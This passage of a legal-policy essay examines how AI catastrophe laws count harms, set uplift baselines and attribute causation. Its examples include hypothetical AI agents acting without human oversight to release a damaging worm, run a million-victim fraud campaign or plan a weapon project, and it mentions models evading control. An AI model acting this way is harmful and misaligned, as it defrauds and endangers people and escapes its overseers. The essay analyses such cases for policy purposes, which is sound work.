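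Suppose an AI agent, without any human oversight, releases a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that does $1.2 million of damage at each of a thousand firms. The infections would clearly be "multiple related incidents" under SB 1047, although the bill counted only damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, the damage adds up to $1.2 billion if the release is the incident, but not if each infection is a separate one. The first reading seems better, because the law describes an incident as "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and the model released the worm once. If the agent instead did the same damage by breaking into the firms one after another over six months, the attacks would still be related but would be much harder to call a single incident.

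A fraud campaign is harder to classify. Suppose an agent, again without human oversight, deceives a million people and takes $1,200 from each. The total is again $1.2 billion, and SB 53 lists "theft by false pretense" among the crimes that count. But the agent has held a million separate conversations, which may not count as a single incident. The July 2025 text would have covered the campaign because it included the words "scheme, or course of conduct". A developer could argue that the legislature removed those words to exclude cases like this one, and a court might well agree. Fraud would then count under SB 53 only if it took an enormous sum at once, perhaps from a bank. The federal draft has no single-incident rule and would presumably cover the campaign.

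Some large harms are not covered even when they count as a single incident. Suppose an update to a popular assistant causes it to give wrong drug doses that seriously injure 200 people over a weekend. The harm is sudden and has one cause, but SB 53 does not cover it, because the assistant has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. Under SB 1047 the only possible category was "comparable severity", and Mowshowitz's amendment would probably have excluded the injuries as the downside of a useful ability. That may be acceptable, since patients can sue and the developer can reverse the update on Monday. A legislature that wanted to cover the case would have to extend its list of harms, not loosen its rule on incidents.

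The EU AI Act's *Article 3* contains a possible middle course. It defines a "widespread infringement" partly as a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. The breaches must have common features, such as the same unlawful practice, and the same operator must commit them, a term that includes both the provider of an AI system and whoever deploys it. The Act does not use this definition to decide which models are dangerous, but it would work well for deciding which harms to add together. The million thefts in the fraud campaign would count together because one operator carried out one practice, while the crimes in Pope's calculation would not, because thousands of people committed them for their own reasons. California could get a similar result by restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" and requiring one person, group or AI agent to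 be behind it.

### The case for counting diffuse harms

Any rule of this kind leaves out large losses. The Consumer Federation's estimate for 2025 is $1,009 per household, and the total is 148 times SB 53's damage threshold. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer, and cites estimates of annual scam losses above $500 billion. If AI made fraud twice as common, the extra losses could exceed those from many single disasters, but a law with a single-incident rule might never apply.

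There are still reasons to treat such losses differently. Fraud happens constantly, so governments can measure it, notice when it grows and change their rules. They may not get that chance with an engineered epidemic. Fraud is also already a crime, and other laws protect consumers. But police often cannot find or reach the fraudsters, and a law against fraud does not require a model's developer to do anything. These gaps are a better argument for specific duties on fraud, such as blocking accounts that run scams, than for calling a model catastrophic because many people each use it to do a small amount of harm.

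A more serious objection is that small harms may compound. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

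Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, attackers use insecure household devices as tools, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information begin to riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

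In this scenario, the cyberattack could meet SB 53's definition if the model acted without human oversight. But the law would not cover the earlier damage that weakened society and made the attack so much worse, because a single-incident rule counts only the attack's own effects.

Adding up dollars probably would not help, though. Pope's sum grows with every fraud, whether or not the frauds affect anything else, while Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on harms interacting, as when lost trust makes a blackout harder to manage. Two societies could lose the same amount to scams and differ greatly in how well they would survive an attack on the grid. The scenario is also a thought experiment and gives no way to measure how close a society is to collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical thresholds to other work.

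Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by arguing that this is a reason to build better monitoring. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data for accumulative ones, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A law on developers could define catastrophe narrowly and still require them to report the smaller harms they find. SB 53 does not require this, because its reporting duty covers only harm from a catastrophic risk and a few other serious events. If a million-victim fraud campaign is not a single incident, the developer whose model ran it probably does not have to tell the state.

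### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act takes a wider approach. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

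This definition doesn't require an incident or set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Recital 110, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, mentions effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. It also states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach. So in the EU, the popularity that makes Pope's total look unfair is a legitimate reason for concern. Much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario would fall within the definition.

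The definition might also cover ordinary side effects if it didn't require the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Older and weaker models also write phishing emails and make medical mistakes, so those risks are hardly specific to the most advanced ones. The requirement therefore partly serves the same purpose as California's single-incident rule. But its meaning changes with the technology, because the abilities of today's most advanced models may no longer count as "high-impact" once newer models surpass them, even if those abilities are as dangerous as before.

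The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act, narrows the definition in practice. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
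- "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories to the code must also list possible risks beyond these four, drawing on examples as varied as public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. This resembles the "comparable severity" category, except that the developer makes the first judgement and has more guidance. This guidance includes six characteristics that help to show that a risk is systemic. Two of them, that the harm can happen quickly and that a few actors or events can cause it, are close to Mowshowitz's "acute and concentrated". Another, that a risk can set off further risks or chain reactions, is closer to Kasirzadeh's concern. None of the six is a strict condition, so a slow and scattered harm can still qualify.

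The experts who led the drafting of this part of the code wanted a narrow scope. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

Even so, the code lists harmful manipulation, a diffuse harm, among the risks that every signatory must consider. An advanced model that could deceive a million people with a story tailored to each would plausibly pose this risk. A signatory would have to assess it before putting the model on the market, and would not first need to decide whether a million deceptions count as one incident.

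## Comparing the harm with what is possible without the model

Pope's calculation included losses from crimes that involved a model even if the model made no difference. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with the newest model might have written them just as well with an older one or by hand. Excluding such cases requires comparing what a criminal can do with the model to a baseline of what the same criminal could do without it. Legislators have to decide what that baseline includes.

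A legal definition without a baseline treats a model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook the same as one that solves a problem no textbook covers. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 therefore included only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. That wording leaves open which other tools a criminal would still have and how much extra difficulty is significant.

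### Acme and Zenith

A law could use at least four baselines:

- This model only: the criminal has everything that exists, including rival models, except the model in question.
- No covered model: the criminal has the internet, books, ordinary software and any AI model that the law does not cover.
- No hazardous model: the criminal also has every covered model that is not itself hazardous.
- Public information: the law does not compare difficulty, but disregards information that the criminal could have found in public sources.

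Mowshowitz illustrated the choice with two fictional companies, Acme and Zenith, whose models are equally good at helping with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Suppose a gang would need two years to break into a power grid's control systems by itself, but only a month with either model, and it uses Acme's.

A gang might use Acme's model to complete an attack in a month, when Zenith's model would have worked just as fast and the attack would have taken two years with neither. If the baseline removes only the model the gang used, Acme can argue that its model made no difference, and Zenith could argue the same if the gang had used its model instead. Neither model would therefore count as hazardous. Under this rule, a hazardous model would lose that status once a competitor released an equivalent one.

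The March text avoided this by removing all covered models from the baseline. The gang would then need two years, so both models count. But under this baseline, models that are merely useful can count too. Suppose a third company's covered model has no information about power grids but handles the gang's correspondence, bookkeeping and scheduling so well that the preparations take one year instead of two. The attack is significantly more difficult without a covered model, so a model that does only office work has a hazardous capability. The payroll example did not count in 2024 because ordinary software can run a payroll. As covered models get further ahead of ordinary software, more everyday help will count as hazardous.

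Mowshowitz proposed adding safe covered models to the baseline. The June 2024 amendment did almost the same by adding models that qualified for the limited duty exemption, which was meant for models without hazardous capabilities. If an exempt model could do the gang's office work equally well, the third company's model would no longer count as hazardous. Acme's and Zenith's models still would, as long as neither qualified for the exemption.

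This baseline is circular because evaluators must know which models are hazardous before they can test whether any one model is. Mowshowitz accepted that either both Acme's and Zenith's models are hazardous or neither is, but the definition is consistent with both answers. If both are classed as hazardous, the baseline excludes them, the gang would need two years without them, and both therefore meet the definition. If neither is, each is in the other's baseline, the gang could use one in place of the other, and neither meets the definition. In practice, the order of release would usually settle the matter, as long as somebody notices what the first model can do. If Acme releases its model first, evaluators compare it with older exempt models and find a large gap, and Zenith's model later faces the same comparison.

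| Baseline | Acme's and Zenith's attack models | A covered model that only speeds up office work |
|---|---|---|
| This model only | Neither counts | Does not count if a rival does the work as well |
| No covered model | Both count | Counts if the attack is much harder without it |
| No hazardous model | Both count, unless both pass as safe | Does not count if a safe model does the work as well |
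| Public information | Both count, unless public sources give much the same help | The exclusion does not apply, because office work is not information |

### A baseline that rises with each release

A model evaluator who commented on the June amendment worried that dangerous models would go undetected. Evaluators had usually compared a model with resources such as web search. If the baseline also included models that nobody had classified as dangerous, a new model could pass while being as dangerous as any that had been missed. The evaluator was fairly confident that some open-weight models, which anyone can download, already gave criminals a little help.

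Suppose a law counts only models that raise an attacker's chance of success by at least half, and each new model raises it by 15 per cent over the last. No single model would ever count, but after five releases the chance would have doubled. A model with a hazardous capability did not qualify for the exemption, so a court could have removed it from the baseline once someone discovered the mistake, but a court could not have removed a model that was too small for the bill to cover. A legislature could instead fix the baseline at a date, for example by including only tools that existed before 2023. That would stop the baseline from rising, but the law would eventually attribute to new models help that everyone had been getting elsewhere for years.

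Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind. It describes an open-weight model that the company released after judging its risks against "comparable open-weight models". On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 open models, although four others were within about a point. The median expert scores below 31 per cent on questions in their own field. Beam therefore did very well on this test compared with experts, but added almost nothing to what other open models could already do. Reflection called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

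Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to plan, only on paper, the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The ten who used Beam scored 0.4 on average, and the ten who used Kimi K3, another open model, scored 6.6. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros are some evidence for that, but the trial had no group without a model, so it cannot show what either model adds to internet access. It can at most suggest that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, which is the argument Acme would make about Zenith.

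### Information the public can already find

SB 53 has no test for how difficult a harm would be without the model. Its nearest equivalent, as AGORA reproduces the law, is the exclusion for information that people could already get "in a substantially similar form" from another source, as long as that source is not a foundation model. The exclusion easily covers a model that recites an encyclopedia article. Acme could not use it by showing that Zenith's model gives the same information, because Zenith's model is a foundation model. Acme might be able to cite a website where someone has posted Zenith's answers, since the website is arguably a separate source. If courts accept that argument, this baseline will rise too.

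The exclusion is harder to apply to the kinds of help that make language models useful to a novice. Gathering scattered facts into a plan is the easiest case to judge, because the separate sources, like the virology papers in Calvin's example, don't set out the plan. The exclusion would probably apply only if someone had already published a manual that did the same job.

Help with correcting a mistake is harder to find in public sources. If a novice describes a failed experiment and the model identifies the error, the answer depends on what that person did. Troubleshooting guides exist for many laboratory methods, but a guide that lists thirty possible causes is a poor substitute for being told which one applies. A court should be slow to call the guide and the model's answer substantially similar, even if a developer argues that the guide contained the answer.

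Tutoring is the hardest case to compare, because each answer may be ordinary. Over two months, a model might answer five hundred questions that a textbook also answers. If a court compares the answers one at a time, the exclusion covers them all. If it considers the course as a whole, the model also provided patient teaching and chose what to explain next, which no textbook does. The second approach fits the law better, since SB 53 lists "expert-level assistance" with certain weapons as a danger and excludes only information, but the text doesn't require it. A legislature could settle the point by telling courts to consider the model's assistance as a whole.

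### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the baseline resources. Researchers usually measure it by giving some people a model and others only the baseline, then comparing how well they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials as a direct way to measure marginal uplift.

The best-known early trials, which RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, asked people to plan biological attacks. RAND, a research institute, used 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, and found no statistically significant difference in quality between plans made with and without a model (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale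 for accuracy, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Models then improved quickly on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether such a model could help a novice in a laboratory, and previous laboratory trials had involved ten people at most.

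*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The trial mainly measured how many people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

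Of the 77 people with models, 4 finished (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a result just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in general, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Since both groups could look up the same public information, any real difference came from how the models selected, explained and corrected it. A legal definition that excluded public information however it was presented would miss that help.

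After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect somewhere in between. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate, because the researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish and far fewer did. They calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

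The result also comes from models that are now out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. For the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most failed for lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that many had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41 per cent. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find more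 uplift.

Trials done on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of problems that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The main models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were also used in the laboratory trial. The same generation of models therefore produced an estimated ratio of about four on written problems and about one and a half in the laboratory, and each side in a legal dispute could cite the estimate that favoured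 it.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to a legal test, for Amazon, on a model before its release. The 527 participants were non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. They planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some had a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others planned with a search engine and then revised their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

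Before seeing the results, the researchers defined "material uplift" as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological attacks met this test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after Amazon added safeguards. In all four fields, however, experts rated some of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, from 19 per cent of biological plans to 69 per cent of chemical ones. California's SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" and not to uplift, so on the same evidence the model might have met the law's wording for biological weapons but not a test that used a baseline.

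### Whether a court could use the numbers

None of these trials gives a court a number for "significantly more difficult", partly because "significantly" means different things in law and in statistics. A statistically significant effect is one that chance would rarely produce, and it can be tiny. The bill presumably refers to a large effect, but a legislature cannot learn from a trial how large the effect must be.

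Law and science also require different levels of proof. Hong and colleagues put the probability that models help at all with a typical laboratory task at 85.5 per cent. Scientists would usually say this had not shown an effect, but a civil court that asks what is more likely than not could find that the models did help. The court would find it harder to apply a law that required the model to double the chance of success, because the best estimate is that models multiply it by 1.42, but the interval extends well above 2.

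A legislature could put a number in the statute, but the choice of scale would matter as much as the number. Amazon's rule requires an increase of ten percentage points when experts estimate an attack's chance of success. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent would meet this requirement, but a rise from 1 to 9 per cent would not, even though it would make success nine times as likely. For mass-casualty weapons, where the starting chance is very low, a multiple probably makes more sense than a difference. But measuring a multiple of a small chance requires a large trial. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

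The number also depends on whose difficulty is measured. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* stresses that a study's results are sensitive to its participants and resources. Reflection tested people without a scientific education, about half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, and in OpenAI's early study the experts gained more than the students. SB 1047 did not specify whether the harm had to be more difficult without the model for a novice, a graduate student or a professional. A model that helped only professionals could be more dangerous than one that helped novices, since professionals are much closer to succeeding.

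Even a precise measure of uplift would not measure risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, it makes sense that uplift and risk would differ, because an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive.

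For now, the results of uplift trials are better used as evidence than as a legal threshold. A statute could require developers to run the trials, and could specify the baseline and the kinds of participants and tasks so that the results are at least comparable. A judge or regulator would still have to decide whether the difference the model made was large enough.

### Marginal risk and open weights

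The US government used a related test when it considered whether to restrict open-weight models. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reported on the "marginal risks" of making powerful models' weights widely available, meaning the risks this adds to existing ones. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each kind of risk, and act if a threshold was crossed. Restrictions would be an option where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

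SB 1047 defines hazardous capability without regard to a model's benefits. Under the March text, a model that made an attack much easier had a hazardous capability even if it also helped cure diseases, whereas NTIA would have weighed the cures against the attack. Weighing benefits makes sense when a government is deciding whether to restrict a whole class of models, but it would be a poor way to define a capability, because doing good elsewhere does not make a model less able to help with a weapon.

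NTIA also paid more attention to timing. Once an open-weight model has a capability, removing it from circulation may be impossible, so restrictions work best before the first release. NTIA therefore wanted the government to watch closed models for early warning and to track the "policymaking runway", the time it takes open models to catch up. This partly answers the evaluator's worry about a rising baseline. After a dangerous open model is out, a second one adds less risk, and a marginal-risk test correctly reflects that. The government has to apply the test to the first one, and can use the runway to prepare.

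When the evidence is weak, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. NTIA expected significant evidence of risk before the government restricted a model. To qualify for SB 1047's exemption, a developer had to be able to exclude a hazardous capability. Active Site's trial, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, would have been too inconclusive to justify either a restriction under NTIA's approach or an exemption under SB 1047.

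## Direct help with a harm and general gains in productivity

A baseline test measures how much harder it would be to cause a harm without the model. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of help, so a model that saves a gang a year of office work can get the same result as one that saves it a year of research. A legislature that wants to treat these kinds of help differently has to define how the help must lead to the harm.

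### The payroll argument

In Mowshowitz's version of the payroll example, a model manages a firm's payroll taxes so well that the firm can hire another employee, who then makes a nuclear bomb. The argument that this model is hazardous has five steps:

1. The model makes the firm more efficient.
2. A more efficient firm can do more, such as hire another person.
3. One of the extra things it does leads to a harm.
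4. Without the model, the harm would therefore have been harder to cause.
5. If a harm would have been harder to cause without a model, the model enabled it.

The events in the first three steps could all happen. A baseline test can sometimes rule out the fourth, since ordinary software also runs payrolls, but the test fails once covered models do the job much better. To exclude payroll reliably, a law has to reject the fifth step. The reasoning in that step would also mean that the power company, the employee's physics teacher and the bus to work enabled the bomb, because it would have been harder to build without any one of them.

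The payroll model's help is much less specific than an explanation of how to build the bomb, which is useful for little else. The model saved the firm money, but nothing in its work made the firm more likely to spend that money on a bomb than on a delivery van.

The employee's own decision came between the payroll and the harm, and someone who reads the explanation also has to decide to act on it. A rule that excused every harm involving a later human decision would therefore excuse the explanation as well as the payroll.

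### A proposed exclusion for productivity

Mowshowitz suggested adding a paragraph to SB 1047 to reject the payroll argument. It would have excluded any "generically productivity enhancing dual use capability," such as managing hiring or email, when people used the general gain for something hazardous but the model did not directly enable the hazard. He did not expect anyone to blame the model in such cases and offered the paragraph mostly as reassurance. He thought it more important to add safe covered models to the baseline, which would also have excluded most help with payroll and scheduling.

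The proposal has two conditions, and the second matters more. "Generically" describes the skill, and "directly" describes how the help leads to the harm. If a model fixes a bug in a program that attackers are about to use on a power grid, the skill is generic but the help is direct, so the exclusion would not apply. A legislature that copied only the first condition would exempt all debugging, including this case. However, the proposal does not define "directly", so a court would have to decide how many steps can separate the help from the harm before the help is no longer direct.

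The final SB 1047, as AGORA reproduces it, SB 53 and both versions of New York's RAISE Act contain no such exclusion. The nearest provision covers models combined with other software and excludes harms to which the model did not materially contribute. That could help the developer of a model inside a payroll product, but it leaves open what counts as a material contribution. The drafters instead relied on the verbs in their definitions and, later, on a list of things the model must do for the definition to apply.

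### Five ways to word the contribution

SB 1047 first used "enable", which sets no minimum, and later "materially enabled", which requires the help to be of some importance. But importance is a poor test for excluding help with payroll, because a large gain in efficiency can matter a great deal to a firm that is secretly building a weapon.

Two other phrases describe the help itself. The final SB 1047 uses "precise instructions" in its item on cyberattacks, and SB 53 uses "expert-level assistance" in its item on weapons. The first phrase concerns the content of the answer and the second its quality, so a vague but brilliant hint might count only as "expert-level assistance".

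SB 53 also requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. This is probably broader than "materially enable", because a developer can contribute to an attack that would have succeeded anyway, while enabling an attack suggests making it possible, or at least much easier.

Suppose a group trying to make a biological weapon uses a model for five tasks. The table applies each phrase to each task, as if all five phrases governed weapons. The statutes don't define the phrases, so other readings are possible.

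| Task | "Enable" | "Materially enable" | "Precise instructions" | "Expert-level assistance" | "Materially contribute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails to suppliers | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Probably not |
| Translating a foreign laboratory manual | Yes | If the group could not otherwise read it | If the manual contains them | Unclear | Probably |
| Debugging the group's laboratory software | Yes | If the group was stuck | Only if the fix amounts to instructions | If the fix needs an expert in the field | Probably |
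| Buying laboratory equipment | Yes | If the equipment is hard to get | No | Only if choosing it takes expertise | If the equipment is hard to get |
| Planning the weapon project | Yes | Yes | If the plan is detailed | If an expert would have written it | Yes |

Translation is the hardest task to classify. The model adds no knowledge of weapons, but the group may gain a complete set of instructions that it could not read before. Whether this is "expert-level assistance" depends on which expertise counts. A professional translator is an expert, so a literal reading could include a perfect translation of almost anything the group needs. It seems better to require expertise in making or releasing the weapon, since otherwise excellent bookkeeping would also qualify. Even then, translating a weapons manual might count, because it gives the group an expert's instructions.

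A list of ordinary tasks would not be enough, as buying equipment shows. Filling in an order form is clerical work, whether the order is for a refrigerator or a machine that only a few laboratories need. But choosing the right machine and persuading a cautious supplier to sell it may be among the hardest parts of the project. The same agent could do all three tasks in one session.

None of the five phrases excludes payroll in every case. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) doesn't rely on them to do so, because it requires the harm to involve one of three listed model behaviours. Running a payroll isn't one of them, so it falls outside the definition however much it contributed to the harm. The list excludes payroll more reliably than any verb, but it also excludes unlisted forms of direct help, such as planning a cyberattack that a human supervises.

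### Remote causes and other people's crimes

Courts dealt with remote contributions to harm long before AI. Under tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for a harm, courts usually ask two questions about causation. The first is whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause, normally meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The payroll can pass this test if the employee had no other money. When either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, as with Acme's and Zenith's models, courts often ask instead whether the conduct was a substantial factor.

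The second question is whether the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning the harm was connected closely enough to what made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a driver speeds, and a falling tree hits the car at a spot the car would not yet have reached at the legal speed. Speeding is a factual cause of the injury, but the usual danger of speeding is a collision, so the driver isn't liable for the injury from the tree. Likewise, a developer might carelessly release payroll software that miscalculates wages, but a bombing by an employee is not the kind of harm that makes such carelessness wrongful.

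Proximate cause is harder to show when someone else later commits a deliberate crime. Courts traditionally treated such a crime as breaking the chain of causation, but many now make an exception when the crime was one of the dangers the defendant should have guarded against. A company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed may be liable if a thief uses them. A developer whose model explains how to make a nerve agent looks more like that company than like an employer who pays wages to someone who later commits a crime.

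These limits have already affected suits against technology companies. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about terrorists' use of Google's services, the trial court found that the direct liability claims did not adequately allege proximate cause, according to a court opinion that Twitter (2022) attached to its Supreme Court petition. The trial court also held that Section 230 barred most of the claims.

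New York's legislature wrote similar limits into its first definition of critical harm. Under New York's Senate Bill 6953-B, the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would have counted as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions were met:

- the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm;
- the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities";
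- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Payroll doesn't meet at least the second condition, because hardly anyone who receives a salary builds a weapon with it. The weapon explanation meets the first and may meet the third, if a filter would have stopped it. But the word "probable" is a problem, because a developer can foresee, without thinking it likely, that somebody might use the explanation to kill many people. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, the clause would exclude most of the disasters the law was meant to prevent, because catastrophic misuse of any one model is presumably improbable.

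The clause was also part of a definition that applied both before a model's release and after an attack. A court applying it after an attack would know the attacker and the method. But the bill also prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so before release a developer would have had to predict what unknown people would do and decide whether their crimes would be attributed to it.

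Governor Hochul objected that the bill's broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendment dropped the clause on intervening actors. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm, as a similar provision in the June text allowed, but the act no longer includes the test for deciding that argument. This probably matters little for now, because the amended act penalises failures such as missing reports, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework, not the release of a dangerous model as such.

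### Generally available services

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of the payroll argument in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), where the service was a social network. In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

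The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that ISIS had used the platforms like everyone else, and that providing them to the public was no more culpable than providing email or mobile phones. A phone company does not aid and abet a drug deal just because the dealers made it over the phone, even if conference calling made the sale easier. The family argued that the recommendation algorithms went further by showing ISIS material to people likely to be interested. The Court treated them as part of the infrastructure because they matched all content to users in the same way.

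The companies' connection to the attack was also weak. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms, or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. The family's theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

The Court criticized the lower court for concentrating on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of asking whether the companies culpably took part in the attack. The payroll argument makes the same mistake by treating the firm's gain from the model as a share in what the employee did.

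Under the opinion, a provider might still be liable if it offered routine services in an unusual way, or if its goods were so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would amount to helping with a foreseeable attack. The Court cited a 1943 case about a distributor that had mailed morphine to a buyer in far larger amounts than normal. Justice Jackson, who joined the opinion, added that it was narrow and that its principles might not apply in other contexts.

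A legislature could not simply turn the Court's reasoning into a definition of hazardous capability, for two reasons. First, the case concerned liability for a specific attack under a statute that requires knowledge, while a capability exists before anyone has misused it. Second, a service can be generally available and still dangerous. A chatbot that explained nerve agents to anyone who asked would treat terrorists like everyone else. But it would be much closer to the dangerous goods the Court discussed than to a telephone line, because it would write the explanation itself, while the platforms in *Taamneh* mostly passed on what other people had written.

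### Agents that carry out whole projects

An exclusion for general productivity gains is much harder to defend when an AI agent can do many tasks in sequence with little supervision. Suppose a trained biologist wants to make a weapon, which would take 10,000 hours of work. Only 500 of those hours require knowledge of weapons, which the biologist already has. The rest go into finding premises, writing to suppliers, keeping records, fixing software and managing staff. Working alone for 2,000 hours a year, the biologist would need five years. If an agent quickly does the other 9,500 hours, the biologist could finish in about three months.

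In this case the model has done 95 per cent of the work without giving any information about weapons. An honest company might need any of the same tasks done. If the law excludes general gains in productivity, the developer can argue that none of this help counts, even though the attackers might have abandoned their plan without it.

Mowshowitz's wording partly answers the objection. It covers cases where a model first raises general productivity and someone then uses the gain for something hazardous. A firm can spend payroll savings on anything, but the agent's work contributes directly to the weapon project. A court that judged this work as a whole, instead of task by task, could therefore find that the agent directly enabled the harm. A better exclusion would make this explicit and protect ordinary help only when it is not part of a harmful project.

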